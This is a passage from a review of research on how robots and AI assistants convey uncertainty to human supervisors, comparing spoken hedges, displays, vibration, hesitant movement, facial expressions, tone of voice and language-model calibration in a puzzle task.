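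| Format | First experiment: distance from ideal | Chance of freezing at that point | Second experiment: distance from ideal | Chance of freezing at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | −0.46°F | 51% | +0.05°F | 31% |
| Text | −0.09°F | 37% | +0.36°F | 21% |
| Picture | +0.08°F | 30% | +0.15°F | 28% |

In the first experiment, with 109 people, listeners took too many risks. They typically didn't switch to the safer option until the chance of the road freezing was about 50%, while people shown pictures switched close to the ideal 33%. People given text decided about as well as those shown pictures but were less confident in their choices. Yet listeners trusted their forecasts most, with ratings 6 to 14% above those for pictures and 9 to 17% above those for text. The trust rating combined how useful, clear and accurate people found the forecast.

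The second experiment had 396 participants and five versions of each format. This time speech did not lead to riskier decisions, and listeners' decisions came closest to the ideal. People again trusted speech more than pictures. Only one of the two experiments therefore supports the claim that spoken uncertainty makes people reckless, while both found that people trust speech more. This should concern designers, because listeners' trust was high both when they decided badly and when they decided well, so a robot that speaks its doubt may gain trust from the voice alone.

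Making the forecasts vaguer had little effect on decisions in any format. More hedges, longer pauses and even a questioning tone did not reliably change when people salted. Every spoken and written forecast contained figures, so people could ignore "might" and use the numbers. Hedges may matter more when a robot says "I think it's this one" without giving a number, because its supervisor then has only the hedge to judge by.

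Participants also had nothing else to look at, and no arm was moving towards a box during the task. They could replay the speech, but they played it only once in 72% of trials in the first experiment and 79% in the second. The experiments show how people use each format when they give it their full attention, which a supervisor can rarely do.

### What a display costs a driver

The drawback is clearer in automated driving. A conditionally automated car drives itself, and the person in it may do something else but must take over on request. That person supervises one robot and has a strong reason to look away from it.

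In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people in a driving simulator for 20 minutes on a motorway with patches of fog, which makes a car's sensors less reliable. Everyone had a visual search task on a tablet. Half also had a display in the instrument panel that showed an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The pulse rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, the car prompted the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

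Drivers who had the heartbeat display took over more safely. At the most dangerous moment they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the likelier explanation is that they already knew what was around them. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request to take over, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's attention hardly changed. Their trust in the car also fell as the fog thickened, while the other drivers' trust did not, even though they could see the same fog.

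Throughout the journey, however, these drivers completed fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear air, when the car was most reliable, and they reported more effort. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the display. Several disliked having to watch it constantly for changes. The heartbeat may be part of the problem, because at 50 beats per minute the pulses are 1.2 seconds apart and nobody can judge the rhythm from a quick glance. The number was quicker to read, but the driver still had to look down for it.

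The experiment's design also favored the display. The car failed only once, after the pulse had been at its maximum for 40 seconds, so the design ensured that the estimate tracked the errors, which is the first premise of the argument for speaking up. Drivers might have learned to ignore the display if it had pulsed rapidly through several harmless patches of fog, or had not sped up before the failure.

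In an earlier driving experiment, according to Kunze and colleagues, Helldin and colleagues showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, found that continuous uncertainty information gave drivers a more accurate understanding of the system than conventional alarms did. An alarm sounds only when there is trouble, but a continuous display changes with driving conditions, so drivers can learn which conditions are difficult for the car.

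Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When drivers were occupied with an everyday activity, an uncertainty display on its own seemed to reduce their attention to driving and could lead them to misjudge the situation. Interrupting the activity made them alternate between it and the road. Combining interruptions with the display looked most promising, because drivers then broke off the activity more often on their own.

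The driving results are mixed on whether a display draws attention towards the road or away from it. They are more consistent on the weakness of a silent display, which helps only a driver who looks at it. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people missed changes in such displays after watching them for a long time.

### The edge of vision and the skin

One remedy is a display that drivers can notice from the corner of the eye. Kunze turned from the heartbeat to such displays in a doctoral thesis. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Kunze and others that combined one with vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. Drivers reported a lower workload than with a display they had to look at directly, divided their attention more appropriately and took over control better.

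Krüger and colleagues used touch alone. Their 14 participants wore a belt with 16 small motors while driving in a simulator. When another vehicle was within nine seconds of a collision, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, more strongly as it got closer. If the sensors could identify the vehicle's lane, one motor vibrated. If they could only distinguish front from back, the vibration swept back and forth across the range of possible directions once a second, with a wider sweep meaning less certainty. Like a shaded map, the signal showed both a location and how uncertain it was, but without the driver having to look at it.

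In a foggy tunnel where visibility was only 33 metres for both the driver and the sensors, drivers at their closest were an average of 2.6 seconds from a collision with the sweeping signal and 1.2 seconds without it. On a foggy road where the sensors worked perfectly and the belt gave exact directions, the average was 3.9 seconds. Drivers nevertheless rated the vague sweeping signal about as useful as the exact one, another case in which people's opinions did not reflect a difference in performance. In rain, where drivers could see well, the sweeping signal neither reduced their workload nor annoyed them.

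In the tunnel, however, the drivers who did better had the sweeping signal, which gave them an early but vague warning. Without it, the belt stayed still until a vehicle was within 33 metres. The experiment therefore doesn't show that drivers benefited from knowing the warning was vague. Testing that would require a third version of the belt that picked the likelier lane and signalled it as if it were certain. The participants were also driving the car themselves, with the belt as an assistant, so they were not supervisors in the sense used here.

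### Planning a route on an uncertain map

Some supervisors work mainly from a picture, and they can see uncertainty drawn on it without looking elsewhere. *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026) is a pilot study, with 18 participants, of route planning for autonomous underwater vehicles. The researchers took depth measurements from real trials of prototype vehicles and used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the depth between measured points and how uncertain each estimate is. They drew the uncertainty as a contour map. Over 108 trials, participants drew routes across the map while avoiding marine dangers.

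The researchers varied the settings behind the map and counted how often people redrew their routes. The contour setting generally reduced redraws. The variance setting had a nonlinear effect, and the researchers judged moderate values best for reducing ambiguity, so more detail about uncertainty is not always better. People also accepted less risk in more complex environments.

The study added a second source of doubt, an AI agent whose comments were designed to make participants question how well they had done. The agent's face had one of three levels of realism, and its appearance affected how much people trusted it. Because the map's uncertainty was about the seabed and the agent's comments were about the participant's performance, the study can't show how a display compares with a sentence about the same thing. It also had only 18 participants and varied many things at once, so the results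 are best treated as ideas for larger experiments. They do raise a practical problem for control rooms with both a map and a talking assistant, since a supervisor may redraw a route because of a discouraging remark when the map gave her no reason to.

### The blue box, spoken and drawn

The arm with estimates of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 could either say "Probably this one, about 70%" or show three bars on its camera image for the four seconds before it grips.

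The bars suit a supervisor at a desk with one arm's camera image in front of her. They show the arm's choice, its rival and the gap between their probabilities. Unlike the spoken sentence, they also show her where to send the arm if she finds that the first box is wrong. The second box is then the right one with a probability of 0.25/0.30, or about 83%.

A spoken sentence suits a supervisor who is packing orders across the room and glances at the arm's screen every 20 seconds or so. A display that lasts four seconds has about a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a glance. The arm from earlier sections gets 70 of 100 fetches right and is doubtful on 40, of which 24 are wrong. She would see the on-screen warning for about five of those 24 wrong fetches, but could hear all 24 warnings if the room is quiet enough. Spoken advice also suits someone searching a building, as in *Trust Development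 in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), where a drone flies ahead and reports aloud whether it has detected danger, though the person in the study's videos stops walking to hear each message.

Speech also scales badly. If she has six such arms and each makes one fetch a minute, she will hear a sentence expressing doubt every 25 seconds on average. Some will overlap, and she will have to work out which arm "this one" belongs to. A display can show six sets of bars side by side, and a supervisor at a desk can scan them for the one with two tall bars.

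A designer can use both bars and speech. The bars can stay on the screen for every fetch, while the arm speaks only when a check is worth the supervisor's time. If a check takes one minute and a wrong box wastes five, the arm would speak only when the probability that it has the right box is below 0.80. The sentence can be short, such as "Arm three, two possible boxes", because it only has to make her look at the bars, which show the rest. The interruptions that Seeing Machines found promising worked in much the same way, although those drivers had only one car to watch.

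## How hesitant movement, faces and voices compare with words

In a noisy workshop, a supervisor may not hear a robot arm speak, and many arms have no screen, but she can still see the arm move. If it slows down on the way to a box it is unsure about, the same movement does the job and warns her. A social cue like this has to satisfy the same four premises as a spoken sentence.

### An arm that slows down when it is unsure

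Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It’s Not What You Do, It’s How You Do It*, built a robot that could express doubt only by moving. They attached an electromagnet to a computer-controlled machine tool, which then picked up puzzle pieces and put them in numbered places. A person gave it spoken instructions in German, but it could not answer. It worked in these steps:

1. The speech recogniser passes on each word as it arrives, with an error rate of about 20%.
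2. After each word, the software gives every piece a probability of being the one the person means.
3. The software takes the highest probability minus the second highest as its confidence.
4. When this gap reaches 0.05, the arm sets off towards the likeliest piece, even if the person is still talking.
5. The arm moves faster the higher its confidence has been so far.
6. Above the piece, it waits for 3 × (1 − confidence) seconds, which gives the person time to object.
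7. If the person says "no", the software rules out that piece and chooses again.

For the three boxes with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the gap between the top two is 0.45 and the arm would wait 1.65 seconds. If the two less likely boxes had 0.15 each, it would wait only 1.35 seconds, although the chance of error would still be 30%. The length of the pause therefore depends on the gap, not on how likely the arm is to be wrong.

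Hough and Schlangen compared this robot with a version that always moved at the same speed and always waited 1.5 seconds. Both versions changed course when the person corrected them. Twelve students watched videos of the two robots and, after each piece, rated how confident the robot seemed and how well it had understood. One student did not follow the instructions, which left 11.

The students' ratings of confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with the software's own figure for the robot that varied its speed and waiting time, and 0.40 for the other robot. The second correlation was probably above zero because an arm that sets off for one piece and then turns to another looks unsure at any speed. Ratings of understanding correlated strongly with the software's measure for both robots (0.92 and 0.84), and the difference between them was not significant.

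The students could therefore see roughly how unsure the robot was without being told. But each correlation rests on only 88 ratings, from 11 people watching the same eight clips. The students also had nothing else to do and were looking for confidence because the researchers had asked about it. A supervisor who is packing orders might not notice that the arm took an extra second.

A pause is also hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The robot with fixed timing waited 1.5 seconds above every piece, while the one that varied its timing would wait 1.65 seconds at a gap of 0.45. Someone who saw only one fetch could not tell whether such a pause showed doubt or was the robot's normal pace. A new supervisor would first have to watch the arm do some easy fetches.

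### Hesitant, afraid or just careful

Slowing down is only one way to hesitate. Bector and colleagues describe an unsure robot's behaviour along two dimensions: how far it commits itself towards the goal or away from it, and how much of its movement goes into looking around. They built four motions for an arm moving towards an object, using approaches, pauses, retreats, sideways looks and small twists or shivers. They then showed 55 people animations of all four and asked what state each one expressed.

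| Intended state | Pauses | Retreats | Other features | Viewers who chose that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | One of 1.67 s | None | Fast approach | 47 |
| Curious | Two of 1.25 s | None | Turns 20° to look from the side | 29 |
| Hesitant | Five of 1.67 s | Three slow ones of 5 cm | Slowest approach | 34 |
| Fearful | Four of 1.25 s | One abrupt one of 6 cm | Shivers | 38 |

The most common wrong label for the hesitant arm was "fearful", which 14 people chose. Viewers also described each motion in their own words before they saw the list of answers, and they most often called the hesitant arm "confused". Bector and colleagues acknowledge that showing the four motions together let people match some of the labels by elimination, so people would probably be worse at recognizing a hesitant arm shown alone.

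The viewers also compared pairs of motions that differed in one feature. Almost everyone (54 against 1) found an arm with five retreats more hesitant than an arm with one. Most also saw more hesitation in longer retreats (42 against 8), longer pauses (36 against 5) and a slower approach (37 against 5). Tilting the gripper like a head made no clear difference.

However, longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach also made the fearful arm look more fearful. A designer who exaggerates the hesitation so that nobody misses it may make the arm look frightened. The supervisor might then look for a danger near the arm, when the problem is that there are two blue boxes.

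People can also take hesitation for something other than doubt. In work by Moon and colleagues, a robot arm hesitated when it and a person reached for the same object, and the hesitation was about who should go first. Bector and colleagues cite another study in which pauses changed what people assumed about the object a robot arm was handling. A supervisor who sees an arm slow down could reasonably think it is making way for her hand or carrying something fragile. The phrase "I think" is also ambiguous, since it can express doubt or politeness.

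Hesitating adds little time. On each fetch, the hesitant arm pauses for nearly seven seconds longer in total than the confident arm. Over the 40 doubtful fetches in the earlier example, that adds about four and a half minutes, while checking those fetches saved the supervisor 80 minutes compared with checking nothing. The delay also helps by giving her more time to look up before the arm closes its gripper.

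### Hesitation against a display

Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared hesitation with a visual display by having 36 people work beside a real robot arm. They told participants that a factory mishap might have spoiled some pills. For each package, the arm picked up a box of pills, showed how confident it was that the pills were good, and packed the box. The participant added another box known to be safe, then decided whether the package was ready to ship or needed more testing.

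Half of the participants saw the arm's confidence on a phone attached to its end. The phone showed 100 small pill boxes, with one lit up for each percentage point of confidence, but no number. The other half had to judge the arm's confidence from its movement alone. The arm hovered above the box for 6 × (1 − confidence) seconds, which is about five seconds at 16% confidence and 0.3 seconds at 95%. It then took between five and ten seconds to carry the box to the package, moving more slowly when its confidence was lower.

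Everyone did three rounds of ten packages, in varying order. In one round, the arm's confidence was always 100%. In another, it was between 90 and 99% for eight packages and between 15 and 25% for the other two. In the remaining round, those proportions were reversed.

| Result | Hesitant movement (18 people) | Icons on a phone (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Packages shipped per round, on average | 7.0 | 4.7 |
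| Shipped all ten in the 100% round | 12 people | 7 people |
| Changed their mind in the 100% round | 0 people | 6 people |

Both groups paid attention to the signal. On average, participants shipped 8.4 packages in the 100% round, 7.2 in the high-confidence round and 1.9 in the low-confidence round. The difference between the 100% and high-confidence rounds was not significant.

Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the arm showed 100% confidence. The movement group did better in the 100% round, but they were more willing to ship in general, which helps when every package should be shipped. Their result therefore doesn't show that they read the arm more accurately. The confidence values didn't correspond to real defects, so the experiment also can't show which group would have shipped more bad pills.

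An online test before the experiment shows more clearly what people can read from each signal. Sixty people watched videos of six possible signals and sorted the arm's confidence into levels. Those who saw the hovering and slow travel recognised low confidence 90 to 100% of the time, but high or full confidence only 40 to 60%. With the icons, accuracy was 70 to 90% at every level. A third of a second of hovering is apparently too short for people to tell 94% confidence from 100%.

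The participants' comments fit this pattern. Most of the icon group set a threshold, often 90 or 95%, and some adjusted it as they went. The movement group mostly remembered the arm as either confident or not. Two levels of confidence are enough for many of the supervisor's decisions. With the costs used earlier, she should check any fetch below 80% confidence, and she could easily distinguish a fetch at 40%, with 3.6 seconds of hovering, from one at 90%, with 0.6 seconds. But if shipping a bad box of pills were 50 times as costly as a test, the threshold would be 98%, and she would have to distinguish fetches at 97% and 99%, whose hovering times differ by about an eighth of a second.

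Several people in the icon group distrusted the arm because it always showed 100%. They thought it was overconfident or something had gone wrong, and some wanted to know how it had arrived at the figure. Only a few in the movement group had such doubts. At 100%, their arm moved at its normal speed, so they saw no explicit claim to question. This is a weakness of movement when a robot's estimates are poor, because a display of perfect confidence at least makes some people suspicious.

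After each round, participants were also asked for the arm's average *uncertainty*, but the analysis treated their answers as estimates of its confidence. The true average confidence was about 35% in the low round, 80% in the high round and 100% in the other. The movement group's estimates were 54, 80 and 88%, and the icon group's were 48, 73 and 76%. The mismatch casts doubt on movement's surprisingly good result, because someone who had seen only full displays could sensibly have answered zero.

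Neither the type of signal nor the level of confidence significantly affected overall trust. The two groups also found the robot equally transparent, meaning that they felt they understood how it worked. Both found it slightly less transparent in the low-confidence round, when they most needed to decide whether to overrule it.

### Movement against language

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that directly compares movement with language, although it tested announced intentions, not doubt. The researchers showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or meet a pedestrian at a crossing. Each person watched ten videos and chose the robot's next action from six answers, including "other".

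| Signal | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 14% |
| Body movement | Leaning to the left, or crouching to give way | about 44% |
| Lights | A light on the left | about 58% |
| Speech | "Turning left" | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | "TURNING LEFT" | about 88% |

Language did best by a wide margin, but the test favored it. "Turning left" is practically one of the six answers, while participants had to interpret a lean. The researchers also enlarged the robot's display in the videos, and note that videos may make explicit signals look more effective than they would be in person. On a street, traffic noise can make speech hard to hear, and people may be standing where they can't see the text.

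Language could have a smaller advantage for expressing doubt than for announcing a turn. People disagree about what "probably" means, so it is less direct than "Turning left", although "I'm not sure which box you mean" is just as direct. People are also more familiar with hesitation than with a robot dog's lean. But a supervisor can't tell from hesitation whether the arm has a dirty camera or an ambiguous order. Comparing hesitant movement with spoken doubt on the same fetches would settle the question, but Cohen and colleagues did not do this.

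People also rated their confidence in their own predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.7 with no signal and 4.2 with body movement, even though body movement had tripled their accuracy. Those who saw no signal didn't realise how little they knew. With speech or text, confidence was above 5.5. Differences in trust were not significant.

Adding a second signal that agreed with speech or text did not make predictions more accurate. A second signal could still help a supervisor who is not always looking, but this study did not test that, because participants watched and listened to every clip.

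### Faces

Designers can give robots with faces the expressions that people use when they are unsure. Two projects tried this with on-screen characters rather than robots. *Understanding RUTH* recorded the signals people gave in conversation, labelled them one by one, and reproduced them on an animated head called RUTH. Viewers could distinguish different levels of uncertainty in the animations as well as in videos of real people. In *Natural Expression of a Machine Learning Model's Uncertainty*, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to the output of machine learning models. They collected verbal and non-verbal cues from people, such as saying "maybe" or looking away, and gave them to virtual agents so that an agent could show how far to rely on what it said.

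*Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* also compared two ways of producing facial expressions on Milo, the humanoid robot in the shell-game study described earlier. Milo either used pre-programmed expressions of confidence or copied a human operator through motion capture, so that no two expressions were the same. Both versions had a moving face, so the comparison can't show what a face adds to a spoken statement such as "I am 95% confident".

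It is also hard to keep doubt separate from danger in a facial expression. Schömbs, Goncalves and Johal (2025), in *I can feel the risks by looking at the robot face*, used a lifelike robot head to show the effects of air pollution and cholesterol. Participants moved a slider to change the amount of pollution, and the face showed how it would affect a person. The 28 participants took the risks more seriously and felt more empathy, but the face showed how bad the consequences were, not how likely they were.

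If a robot arm had a face that looked worried, the supervisor could not tell whether there was a 30% chance that it had the wrong box or a 2% chance that it would hurt somebody's hand. She might want to stop the arm in both cases, but she would have to look in different places for the problem. A short sentence can tell her which problem it is: "I may have the wrong box" or "Your hand is close to the gripper."

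### Tone of voice

A robot that speaks always has a tone of voice, even if nobody designed it. In *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch*, Spapens, Vromans and colleagues used recordings of a Dutch speaker to test how much tone matters. He said how likely a plan was to succeed, using 28 probability phrases from "almost never" to "certain". He said each phrase with a falling pitch and with a rising one, as in a question, and with either a neutral face or a "thinking face" with a furrowed brow. The researchers combined each pitch with each face and showed the results to 100 people, mostly students.

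On a scale from 1 to 7, a rising pitch made the speaker seem about 1.5 points less certain, and the thinking face about 1.8 points less. The speaker seemed least certain when the two were combined. Saying "uh" also makes a speaker sound unsure, but less so than a rising pitch, according to an earlier study by Vromans and colleagues.

These effects are large, and a speech synthesiser could cause them by accident. A robot that ended every sentence with a slight upward lilt would sound unsure about everything. However, the study had only one speaker, a man, and people may give less weight to the tone of a voice they know is synthetic.

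*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) followed up the road-salting experiments by testing synthetic voices. The decisions were made by 218 people, and the forecasts came in six voices, three female and three male. The speaker's gender and most features of the voice had little effect on decisions or trust. A higher pitch, relative to other voices of the same gender, made people slightly more confident in their choices. Speech again led to riskier decisions than a picture alone, but this time people did not trust it more, which weakens the earlier finding that they do.

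In an exploratory test with other accents, people seemed to trust forecasts less when they heard them in an Indian or Kenyan accent than in a British or American one. The forecasts were equally good, so if this difference holds up, it reflects prejudice. A company that sells the same robot with a choice of voices could change how much people trust it without changing its estimates.

All six voices slowed down by the same amount for numbers and hedges, so the experiment compared speakers, not degrees of doubt. The earlier road-salting experiments did vary the manner of speaking, but even a questioning tone had no reliable effect on decisions. Tone may have mattered more to Spapens and colleagues' listeners because they heard only phrases such as "likely", while the salting forecasts included figures. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this, but the possibility is another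 reason for a robot to add "about 70%" to "probably".

### When words and manner disagree

A robot's movements can easily seem to contradict its words, especially if separate programs write its sentences and control its arm. The robot may say "This is almost certainly the one" and then move its arm slowly towards the box because a safety rule limits its speed near people. The slow movement looks like doubt to the supervisor, even though the robot's words were confident.

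In the study by Spapens and colleagues, the speaker sometimes created such mismatches by saying "certain" with a rising pitch or a thinking face. With either cue, listeners gave lower percentages for phrases near certainty and higher ones for phrases near impossibility, and their answers varied more. Using both cues together did not increase the variation further.

This pull towards the middle could be dangerous, because a doubtful tone also weakens a warning. Suppose the supervisor would normally take "It's unlikely that this is the right box" to mean about a 20% chance. If the arm says it in a hesitant, rising voice, she may take it to mean 30 or 35% and be *more* inclined to let the arm continue. The same voice would make her more careful after "This is almost certainly the right box". A designer who wants a doubtful tone to make people check more should therefore use it only when the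 robot says it is probably right, and use a firm voice for warnings.

Cohen and colleagues tested robots whose signals openly contradicted each other, for example by leaning left while their text said they were turning right. People were less confident in their predictions when the signals disagreed than when they agreed. The drop was larger when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Even so, people were no less confident than when the robot gave no signal, and their trust fell only slightly.

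A contradiction about direction is easy to notice, because the robot cannot turn both ways. Any conflict between "probably" and a two-second pause is harder to notice, and a supervisor may combine the two without realizing it. She would then count the same doubt twice if both came from the same estimate, or treat an unrelated delay as evidence about the box if the pause came from a safety rule. Neither study had a robot whose speech and movement expressed different amounts of doubt, so we don't know which a supervisor would believe.

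### Does a cue have to be human-like?

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether human-like features help only when they carry information about the machine's errors. One common explanation for all the effects described above is different: people trust machines with human features more because they respond to them as they would to other people. If so, giving any robot a face and an expressive voice could help. Earlier results had already given reasons to doubt this. In a review of 25 studies that Carter and colleagues cite, adding a human-like face explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

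In their experiment, students looked through a simulated submarine periscope and identified 96 ships by type and heading. For each ship, a software adviser called SAM suggested an answer, which the students could accept or replace with their own. SAM's suggestions were correct for half of the ships: all those in clear weather, half in haze and none in fog. When SAM was wrong, it got either the type or the heading wrong, but never both.

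SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It also had one of three voices. The first was a monotone. The second randomly said one part of the answer with a falling pitch and the other with a rising pitch. The third used a rising pitch only for the part that was wrong. Students rated both voices with changing pitch as more human-like than the monotone, with no clear difference between the two.

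| SAM's voice | Trust score | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | Separation of right from wrong advice (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Random changes of pitch | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Rising pitch on errors | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |

The last column gives *d′*, which compares how often students accepted right advice with how often they accepted wrong advice. A *d′* of zero means they accepted both equally often. For someone with no general tendency to accept or reject advice, a *d′* of 2 means accepting about 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, and a *d′* of 4.5 means accepting about 99% and 1%.

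The random voice sounded human but was no more useful than the monotone. The informative voice more than doubled *d′*, and its listeners also improved during the session. The trust questionnaire gave no clear evidence of a difference between the random and informative voices, so it would not have revealed most of these effects on its own.

The study supports the claim that information matters most, but two features of its design made the effect as large as possible. SAM's pitch was never wrong, which no real robot can match. The researchers also told the students in the informative group that SAM's voice expressed certainty and uncertainty, and had them practise until they could tell the two tones apart. The result therefore shows what people can do with a perfect signal they have learned. It does not show whether a supervisor without that training would understand a rising pitch.

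The evidence about SAM's appearance is weaker. Appearance had no effect on trust or performance, but the students didn't rate the humanoid robot as more human-like than the camera lens. The robot got higher ratings only in a follow-up survey, where 17 people saw both pictures. The main experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a machine does look human to people.

Human-like cues could still be easier to learn. Carter and colleagues see them as useful because they let machines convey information in a form that people already understand. They mention an earlier study in which a cartoon figure shrugged to show that a semi-automated car was unsure. Drivers responded faster and relied on the car more appropriately with the figure than without it. The study would have needed a third group, shown an equally informative light or symbol, to test whether the shrug itself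 mattered.

Another line of research started from cues that barely resemble human behaviour. In 2010, Komatsu and colleagues proposed "artificial subtle expressions", simple signals that a device adds to its main message to show its internal state. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) applied the idea to movement. Before giving advice in which it had low confidence, a robot turned slowly and hesitantly towards the person. The signal was meant to be practical and inexpensive, and the first experiments were promising. Later work tried vibration.

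Such signals suit robots that have neither a face nor a natural voice, and a vibrating wristband could reach a supervisor who is looking the other way. A slow turn already has some human meaning, since people also turn to someone when they want help, but the supervisor would have to learn that a vibration means "check this fetch". Someone who works with the same arm every day might need only a few minutes to learn this, much like the practice that Carter and colleagues gave their students. A visitor who walks past the arm once would probably understand a hesitant reach sooner than a vibration.

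## Whether hedges help people tell right actions from wrong ones

Hedges may make a supervisor warier of everything the robot does. That would contradict the fourth premise of the argument for speaking up, which is that she acts on the robot's doubt selectively.

Suppose a supervisor accepts 80% of a robot arm's fetches, right or wrong, when the robot never hedges. If hedges lower that to 60% for both, she stops more mistakes but also rejects more correct fetches, so she is no better at telling them apart. If she still accepts 80% of the right fetches but only 40% of the wrong ones, she is telling them apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates stays at zero in the first case and rises to 40 points in the second.

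General warnings often fail even to make people warier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of chatbots and similar software. In one, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, helping them catch errors and decide when to rely on the system. A hedge could do the same for a single action if that action is likely to be wrong. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues could not test this because a computer placed the hedges at random.

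### A puzzle with look-alike pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its task resembles fetching "the blue box", though no robot was involved. A person (the Helper) sees a target pattern of four puzzle pieces. An AI model (the Worker) sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but not the target pattern. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker chooses one, places it and reports what it has done. The Helper can't see the Worker's board, so a wrong piece can easily go unnoticed.

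Poelitz and colleagues first examined whether the Worker had any useful doubt to express. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. They compared three measures of its confidence in each choice. The raw probability was the one the model assigned to the token that named the piece. The scaled probability used the same token scores, flattened by a fixed factor to correct overconfidence. The elicited belief came from separately asking the model to give each of the 24 pieces a probability.

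| Measure | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Scaled probability | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Elicited belief | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A Worker that relied on the raw probability would hardly ever hedge, though it was wrong almost half the time. The other two measures were much better calibrated, but not clearly better at separating right placements from wrong ones, since the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Even the elicited belief had about the same Brier score as a constant prediction of 50%.

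The researchers then made the task harder and also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They made the instructions vaguer in steps, from giving the number of the piece to saying only "Place the next piece." With each step, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points and the entropy of its elicited belief rose by 0.31 nats, so its uncertainty grew along with its errors. They also replaced some of the other pieces with look-alikes of the target. Each step of this lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 12 points but raised entropy by only 0.05 nats. The two newer models lost about 16 points per step, and their entropy rose by only 0.06 nats.

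With look-alike pieces, the model often moved most of the probability to a single wrong piece, when it should have divided it between several. The researchers compared each turn with distinct pieces to the same turn with look-alikes. The top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The highest probability fell by only 0.07 when the choice changed and by 0.06 when it didn't, so the model was almost as confident in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one.

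A robot arm with this fault might give one of two similar blue boxes a probability of 0.80 when the correct figure for each was about 0.50. It would then give no warning when the supervisor most needed one. The fault matters more for robots than the average scores suggest, because warehouses and workbenches contain many similar objects.

The models also expressed little of their uncertainty. When shown the pieces as images, they asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of instructions. A designer could make them hedge automatically whenever the entropy was above its median. In the researchers' tests, this rule would have added a hedge to 57 to 68% of wrong placements, but also to 41 to 48% of right ones.

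### Five versions of the same move

Poelitz and colleagues studied what people do with such hedges by showing 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded conversations from the Helper's point of view. Each conversation stopped after one of the Worker's placements. Participants judged how likely the placement was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to go on, undo the move, ask the Worker to explain or give a more specific instruction. The conversations came from early puzzles in which 36% of the placements were right.

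Five groups of 41 to 43 people saw different versions of the same moves. In the "oracle" version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no real robot could do. In another, the Worker hedged whenever the entropy of its belief passed a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would hedge about as often as it was wrong.

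| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap in points (before rounding) | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79% | 78% | 1 | 86 |
| Default message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 | 86 |
| Description and oracle hedges | 74% | 36% | 37 | 59 |
| Description and the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 10 | 57 |
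| Default message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 | 83 |

With the default messages, people accepted nearly four-fifths of the moves, whether they were right or wrong. These messages were often vague, and some just repeated the Helper's own words.

A precise description helped a great deal without any hedge, because the Helper knows which piece she wanted and can compare it with the one the Worker describes. A robot arm that says "I'm taking the blue box with the dented lid" lets its supervisor make the same comparison, even if its confidence estimate is useless. But a description would not help her notice a weak grip, because the arm could describe the box perfectly and still drop it.

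Oracle hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 36%, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. The evidence for this extra benefit is weaker than that for the benefit of descriptions, because the reduction was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

The hedges also made people less likely to accept moves that had none. On wrong moves with a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% in the description group to 34%. On wrong moves without one, it fell from 51% to 37%, while on right moves it fell only from 79% to 74%. One explanation is that a few hedges made people read all the descriptions more carefully. General wariness can therefore be useful if people are able to find out which actions are wrong. A supervisor who hears only "I think it's this one" has to look at the box to find out.

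### When the hedges miss

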